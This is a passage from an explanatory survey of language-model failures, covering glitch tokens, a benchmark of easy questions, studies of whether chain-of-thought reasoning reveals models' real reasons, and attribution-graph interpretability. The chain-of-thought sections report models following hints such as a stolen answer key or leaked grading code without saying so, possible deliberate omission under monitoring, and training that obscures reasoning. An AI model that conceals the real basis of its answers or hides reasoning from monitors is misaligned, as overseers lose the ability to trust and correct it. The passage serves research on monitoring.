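P(token *i*) = exp(*h*·u_i) / Σ_k exp(*h*·u_k).

Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others. If a token never comes next, training keeps lowering its score until the model gives it almost no probability in any context. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same token vectors for input and output.

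### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding the fault by accident. When they grouped tokens with similar vectors into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them lay close to the centre of all the vectors.

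A web search did not explain the strings, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 replied that it could not hear the request, spelled out unrelated words, or answered with insults such as "You're a jerk."

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token on the list. It seemed to get a few thousand wrong, and they gave those to ChatGPT in groups of 50. That left 374 that neither model had repeated correctly. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". Many were pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so were "truly weird". An ordinary test would probably have missed them, as it would other rare inputs.

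### Why some vectors stay untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the token list from one collection of web text and trained the models on a more carefully selected one. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post traced several of the strings to Reddit users who counted upwards together, one number per comment. Some had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their names would have been frequent enough to become tokens. Developers would have had good reason to leave comments containing only a number out of the training text. The answer "182" suggests that a few such comments remained, since the name would have appeared next to numbers.

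Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this explanation on many models. GPT-NeoX has few under-trained tokens. Its developers built the token list from the same text they used to train the model, and the model failed to repeat only 1% of the tokens that Land and Bartolo considered most suspicious. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training text, failed on about 18%. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, failed on 20%, compared with 7% for the largest GPT-2. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among GPT-J's confirmed failures but not among GPT-2's. The fault therefore depends on how well the token list matches the training text, not just on the string.

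A token can also go untrained even when its text is common. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens from shorter ones, which it keeps in the vocabulary. Once " TheNitromeFan" is a token, the tokenizer rarely uses the fragment " TheNitrome", so that fragment hardly ever reaches the model. A single document can create tokens that are rare in training. In the published data for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, Land and Bartolo found that several such tokens came from one file, which repeated a long piece of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

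### Finding the tokens from the weights

The explanation predicts that under-trained tokens should have recognisable vectors. Where input and output vectors are separate and the developers used weight decay, an unused token's input vector should be very short. Output vectors should point in a similar direction for all unused tokens, because training has pushed them all the same way. Land and Bartolo therefore average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u_ref, and calculate how far every other token's vector differs from it in direction:

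distance = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖).

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They count a token as a confirmed failure if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training, so Land and Bartolo could check the method directly. The vector-based measures closely followed these counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When the researchers prompted OLMo with all 49,575 tokens they could test, 191 failed. The 993 most suspicious tokens included 175 of these failures, whereas a random selection of that size would have included about four.

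The method needs access to the weights, but its results can also apply to closed models that use the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo took strings that had failed in open models and tried them on OpenAI's models. Models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings. GPT-4o had a new token list with its own under-trained tokens, including phrases apparently taken from Chinese advertisements.

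In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) also used only output vectors to find an under-trained token in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Users had already reported this token, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction confirmed afterwards.

### How common the fault is, and how well repairs work

The fault has persisted in newer models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which the two models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar behaviour in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

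How common these failures are depends on the definition. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed failures for 0.1% to 1% of a model's tokens. Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open models, several of them from 2026, and report that 12% to 20% were faulty. But they counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. About 7% to 10% failed the repetition test. Even that test is stricter than Land and Bartolo's, because a single inexact answer counts as a failure, and it includes fragments of characters that Land and Bartolo left out. Many of the tokens that failed it may be like "bsite", whose vector is trained well enough for the model to answer with the right whole word. The higher figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown.

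Tang and colleagues' repair avoids the faulty vector by giving the model the same text as different tokens. One way to do this is to delete the rule that creates the token, but this can break other words that depend on the rule. In one model, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer had built from it. Deleting such rules across that model's list of faulty tokens left more faulty tokens than before.

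GlitchPatch changes only the tokenizer's output, not the tokenizer itself. For each faulty token, it searches in advance for other ways to divide the same characters, tests the most promising ones on the model, and saves the best if it passes a further check. When the token later appears in a prompt, the program substitutes the saved sequence and leaves other tokens unchanged. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average, and 82% of those the model had failed to repeat. The best of three methods that change the model's weights or activations repaired 71%.

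These results support the diagnosis, since the characters stay the same and only the vectors change. But replacing each token with the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built it repaired only about 40% of the tokens. A trained vector is therefore not always enough, and part of the higher figure comes from searching for a split that works. The repaired models still made many mistakes, although their average accuracy on questions, copying and code containing faulty tokens rose from 45% to 68%.

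Preventing under-trained tokens may be easier. Land and Bartolo recommend building the token list from text that represents the training data and checking for unused tokens after a small trial run. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers whose token lists differ only in the last 10%. When that part could include sequences of several words, the model had far fewer under-trained tokens than when it contained only words and pieces of words.

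Researchers understand this fault unusually well because they can trace it from the training text to the model's answers. The training procedure explains why the model learns nothing about a token missing from that text, and token counts show which ones were missing. Researchers can use the tokens' vectors to predict which strings will fail, and replacing the tokens usually helps. None of this explains why the model replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute". The training text hardly constrained that token's vector, which is an extreme form of underspecification. The answer therefore depended on where the vector ended up and how the rest of the network processed it.

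### Easy questions and repeated tries

Most wrong answers have no such obvious trace in the weights. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that need no specialist knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

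Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From *c* correct answers out of *n* = 6, the researchers calculated three measures:

- Single-try accuracy is *c*/*n*.
- The chance that at least one of four tries is right is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4).
- The chance that all four tries are right is C(*c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model is right in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Any four of those tries include at least three correct answers, so the chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four tries from six, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%.

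| Correct out of six | Single try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |

Six answers give only a rough estimate for one question. If a model's true chance of success were 5/6, four new tries would all succeed 48% of the time, not the estimated 33%. These errors tend to cancel out when the researchers average over hundreds of questions.

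The main measure is the chance that all 16 answers in a family are right, calculated by multiplying the all-four figures for its four questions. A model that always gets three of the questions right and gets the fourth right on five of six tries has an average single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of only 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%.

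| Model | Single try | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

A model can have a lower family score because it consistently gets certain questions wrong, rather than because its answers vary from one try to the next. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from about a dozen questions that it nearly always got wrong. As a result, it got all 16 answers right in many more families than the roughly 70% expected if its errors had fallen at random. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model never answered correctly and half to inconsistent answers.

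Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability, since the models almost always gave at least one right answer in each family of questions. That standard is very easy to meet, because a model that answers one question in a family correctly meets it even if it always fails another.

Failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, which is better evidence for their conclusion. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. A model that could not count at all would have done badly on all four versions of a counting question.

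### Where the errors occur

Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, and most of the rest were refusals or answers that ran out of space. Refusals occurred only with Anthropic's models. If refusals and the other failures without an answer were counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Kelly and colleagues had another language model classify the wrong answers, using one failed response for each combination of model and question. It classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception, mostly mistakes about position or direction and miscounted objects. A second model assigned the same category in 84% of cases. Only 58% of the questions included images, so those questions produced a disproportionate share of the errors.

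Longer reasoning helped much less with images. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, the opposite of the models.

"Visual perception" describes the kind of mistake but doesn't explain how the model made it. Suppose a model counts five keys on a ring that holds six. The image it received may have been too coarse, its activations may have merged two overlapping keys, or it may have represented all six and then written the wrong number. A language model that reads the answer cannot tell which of these happened, and neither can a second one that agrees with it.

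The variants are not designed to separate causes either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures in total. Something about that variant must be difficult for many models, but the scores do not show what it is. Researchers could change one feature at a time, such as by separating the overlapping keys or enlarging the picture, and see when the errors stop. They could also study activations to check whether the model had represented the missing key.

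### How far the scores apply to ordinary use

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating how common they are. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected, so most scores come from models that were not used in that selection.

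The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each seed question without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right, a lower rate than that of the best models. Even this figure is inflated, because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people got right. They didn't test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question. If people made mistakes at random at the same rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Some questions are still much harder for models than for people. All four people solved 86 of the seed questions, but at least one model made an error on 60 of those.

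A model's written steps may not reveal the cause of an error. In 132 of the cases that Kelly and colleagues classified, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

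## Whether a language model's written reasoning gives its reasons

Many current language models write a chain of thought (CoT), often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

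A model's chain of thought is output, like its answer. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the text to describe the activations behind them. For instance, a model may add two numbers by one method and describe another. Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so in the hint experiment they give it a reason for its answer, in the form of a hint, and check whether the text mentions it.

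### How the hint experiment works

The usual version has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. They keep the case only if the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

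The faithfulness rate is then

(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the suggested option on 200 of them when the hint is added. Its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80 of those 200 cases, so the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 800 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

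Some of the 200 switches may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it also switches to the suggested option on 20 questions when the researchers repeat them without the hint. The hint then accounts for about 180 switches, and if these include all 80 acknowledgements, the acknowledgement rate is 44%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) collects up to 500 answers to each question with each hint and without one, which shows how much the hint changes the probability of an answer.

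### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the experiment in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They placed worked examples before each question in which the correct option always came in the same position. This swayed the models' answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the models' reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the biased examples.

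Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six types of hint to test whether models' written reasoning acknowledges the hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of faithfulness.

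Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. A hint in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

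Many models write a thinking text, which users may not see, before their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. Words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and none of its final answers in those cases contained such words.

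Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss much of the evidence. The size of the gap is less certain, because Young searched for keywords that included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". These words can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and are more likely to appear in a long thinking text than in a short answer. Counting them in the runs without hints would show how much this affects the measured gap.

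Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate. The study covered 9,154 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models deliberately leave hints out of their reasoning.

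The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it is not comparable with Young's 69.7%. Mehta's totals imply that models chose the hinted wrong option without mentioning the hint in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials without an instruction to look for hints. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* deliberately includes trials in which the hint did not change the answer, because a model is also harder to monitor when it doesn't mention a conspicuous cue.

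The evidence for deliberate omission is also weak. Asking a model whether it noticed a hint suggests to the model that there was one. In another of Mehta's tests, models told to look for hints reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none.

### Why the measured rates differ

In *Lie to Me*, Young used two methods to judge the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed any text without them to a panel of three language models. The second asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The table shows the percentage of cases each method counted as faithful.

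| What the hint tells the model | Switched answers | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer earlier | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
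| All five | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. A model may write that the professor favours B and that it will check, then argue for B on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint may not. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports agreement between methods as low as 0.06 for such hints, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

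Under both methods, the type of hint affects how often models acknowledge it. According to Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged a stolen answer key more than twice as often as an answer they had supposedly given earlier, perhaps because a stolen key is strange enough to prompt a comment. A study's overall rate therefore depends on its mix of hints. If each of the five types had equal weight, the 69.7% would fall to 63.3%.

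These choices help explain why results for one model can differ so much. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiment on thirty models and could not fully reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. Redwood's rate was far higher than Anthropic's when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to Anthropic's when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same texts.

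One of the texts on which the judges disagreed concerns an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The hint was leaked grading code that accepted only option B, which was to seek a court order appointing a guardian. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text mentioned the code several times and went back and forth between the options, but it favoured C, respecting the refusal, and ended there. The final answer was B, justified by the high stakes and the patient's lack of family. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the reasoning faithful on the grounds that it mentioned the code and that DeepSeek-R1 would not have reached B without the code. Claude 3 Opus labelled it unfaithful because it included arguments against relying on the code. The thinking text does reveal the likely influence, but someone who read only its conclusion would expect the final answer to be C.

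Redwood Research also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the models sometimes answered correctly without help. A wrong hint is more likely to conflict with the model's own working, so the model may have more to comment on. Experiments that use only wrong hints could therefore overstate how often models acknowledge correct ones.

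### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A hint experiment tests whether the written reasoning omits a reason for the model's answer, but not whether the model used the steps it did write. The answer may depend on those steps, or it may be determined before the model writes them.

Lanham and colleagues used two tests to tell these apart. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model already gave its eventual answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it. In the edited-step test, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed.

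In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the figure in its reasoning, even though the question still contained the right one.

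The table gives results for a model with 175 billion parameters on four of the eight sets of questions. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
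| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer whatever happened to its reasoning. It depended on its reasoning far more for algebra. On the logic puzzles, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Larger models usually depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion.

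These models wrote about four sentences per question, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The edited-step test also becomes harder to interpret as models improve, because a model that corrects the planted mistake will give the same answer as one that ignores its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes truncation, which tests whether a model needs its reasoning, from inserting an error, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

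Reasoning can pass both tests and still omit the main reason for an answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to write steps that favour B, and the answer B would then depend on those steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports examples of this in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. After one stage, the model often worked its way back to the hinted answer and presented it as its own insight. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still describe its reasons accurately.

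### When a task requires written reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. To solve a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some researchers therefore expect the written reasoning to be most informative about complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage, which is also what they most want to detect.

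METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation. Since the answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

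METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires a model to acknowledge the clue it was given, while the relaxed one requires only that every major step appear in the text. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23, its reasoning meets only the relaxed standard. Models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even with complex clues. METR found only three possible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning.

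METR then had OpenAI's o3 model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and decide whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so simple that the solver didn't need to write anything down.

These are strong results, but the conditions favoured detection. The problems were too hard for the models to solve unaided, so a correct answer reached without a clue's steps would have no valid working behind it, which is easy to notice. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. False alarms would also be a problem if the behaviour were rare. If 1 run in 1,000 used a clue, then in 100,000 runs o3 would correctly flag about 99 of the 100 that used one and wrongly flag about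 3,800 that did not.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the same idea on 11 models, using 60 questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer. A complex hint gave it as a calculation, such as X + D, where the letters are numbered from A = 0 and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to C.

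The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work it out or because it is less inclined to follow one that takes effort. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

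Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on those tasks by at most 12 points. As models improve, they may be able to do more without written reasoning.

So far, models often spell out steps that they could skip. Dhoot and colleagues found that unacknowledged use of the more elaborate hints never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, even where the model could work out the hint without written reasoning. They warn that models might lose this habit if training penalises text that a monitor flags. Baker and colleagues had earlier found that such training could make the reasoning obscure while the underlying behaviour continued.

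Part of the dispute is about what a chain of thought should contain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since no short text could list every influence on an answer. That is a good defence of checking the text for signs of trouble, but it is less help to someone refused a loan if the text omits the influence that decided the case.

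### What written reasoning can establish about one decision

Written steps can support an answer whether or not the model relied on them. For example, a reader can check a model's proof and, if it is valid, accept the conclusion. But a correct answer is not evidence that the model used the written steps to reach it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

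If the written reasoning mentions a hint, the model evidently processed it, although it may not have followed it. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hint changes 20% of a model's answers, and that the reasoning mentions the hint for 10% of the unchanged answers. If the reasoning mentions it for 70% of the changed answers, then the hint changed about 8% of the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it. If the reasoning mentions it for only 25% of the changed answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the figure is about 17%. That is close to the 20% for all answers, so the omission is hardly any evidence that the hint had no effect.

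A reader also cannot reliably identify unfaithful reasoning by studying it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on five datasets of reasoning already labelled for faithfulness. On reasoning from the model Qwen3, a language model acting as judge had a balanced accuracy of 44% to 67%, and a truncation test had 51% to 72%. Guessing would give 50%.

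Repeating a decision with one factor changed is more informative than reading a model's written reasoning. If a hospital suspects that a patient's sex influenced a model's recommendation, it can submit the same record several hundred times with each sex and compare the results. A clear difference would show that sex affected the recommendation, even if the written reasoning never mentioned it.

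## Reading a language model's reasons from its internal activity

A model's written reasoning may omit the hint that decided its answer, but the hint can only have affected the answer through the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. Anyone with the model file can record all of them, though a large model may compute millions per token, and few have an obvious meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for the meaningful ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

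### How researchers build an attribution graph

Researchers first need units they can interpret. Many had given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations, *h*, as a sum of patterns d_i from a long learned list, each with a strength f_i of zero or more:

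ĥ = Σ f_i d_i.

Training adjusts the patterns and strengths to minimise

‖*h* − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two neurons and the learned patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (0.7, 0.7) from the first two patterns at strength 0.7 each, or from the third alone at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the pair and λ for the third alone, so training favours the third pattern. The formula doesn't show whether the network treats that pattern as a single concept.

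The formula also doesn't require the patterns to be readable. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or another model has to label each pattern afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active. A label that fits those texts may describe something that is only correlated with what the pattern does.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token separately. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Substituting it for the MLPs produces a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret.

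For a given prompt, the researchers then trace influence through the replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its activations.
2. They run the replacement model and add an error term wherever its features fail to reproduce the original's activations.
3. They hold the attention fixed at the values it had in the original. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus errors.
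4. They keep the strongest connections, group features with similar meanings and draw the result as a diagram, called an attribution graph.

For example, a feature for Texas might receive a total input of 10, with 7 from features for Dallas, 2 from features for the word "state" and 1 from an error term, which is influence the method measures but cannot explain.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

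In one example, the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to activate features that made "Austin" a likely answer. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route through Texas was not the only influence on the answer.

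A graph like this is a hypothesis. The model might have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals go with "Austin", and the Texas features might have had no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California in their place. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", which would not have happened if the Texas features had no effect.

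The result is convincing partly because it was so specific. Damaging a network almost anywhere can change its answer, but few changes would produce the capital of the state that the researchers had substituted. The result also partly answers the worry that the replacement model might reach the same outputs by a different method. As Šekrst and Geld note, the features belonged to the replacement, but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the features had misrepresented the original, swapping them would probably not have had the predicted effect.

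### A sum the model described incorrectly

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59, the graph contained two main routes. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and computed that the total ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the exact last digit together give 95.

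The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens), but the graph contained no such procedure.

The model's explanation was unfaithful, although its answer was correct. The hint experiments would not have detected this because there was no hint to leave out. Such an explanation doesn't require any intention to mislead. Training had adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right, and the model had learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1.

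### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The published cases are therefore selected from those that worked, and the method will probably fail on a new prompt.

One reason is that the error terms sometimes carry much of the influence. The method also takes the attention as given, so the graph won't explain why the model selected one earlier word over another, even when that was the important step. Each graph also takes a lot of skilled work to interpret.

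A readable result does not by itself show that the method has worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard statistical methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain. The paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, and even methods based on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. As with heatmaps, researchers need to know what the method would produce if there were nothing to find.

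### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that replaces the labelled features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from three copies of the same language model. The first copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The other two learn to translate them:

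1. The target reads some text, and the researchers take its activations at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with these activations inserted where a token's vector would normally go. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of activations.
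4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely in future.

The method's main advantage is that no one has to supply correct descriptions, since nobody knows what they would be. But the verbalizer wrote nonsense without some preparation, so the researchers first trained it on summaries of the text that the target had been reading. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine which features of the text a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer thus began by imitating another model's guesses, and a penalty during later training discouraged it from moving too far from their style.

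The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − h̄‖²),

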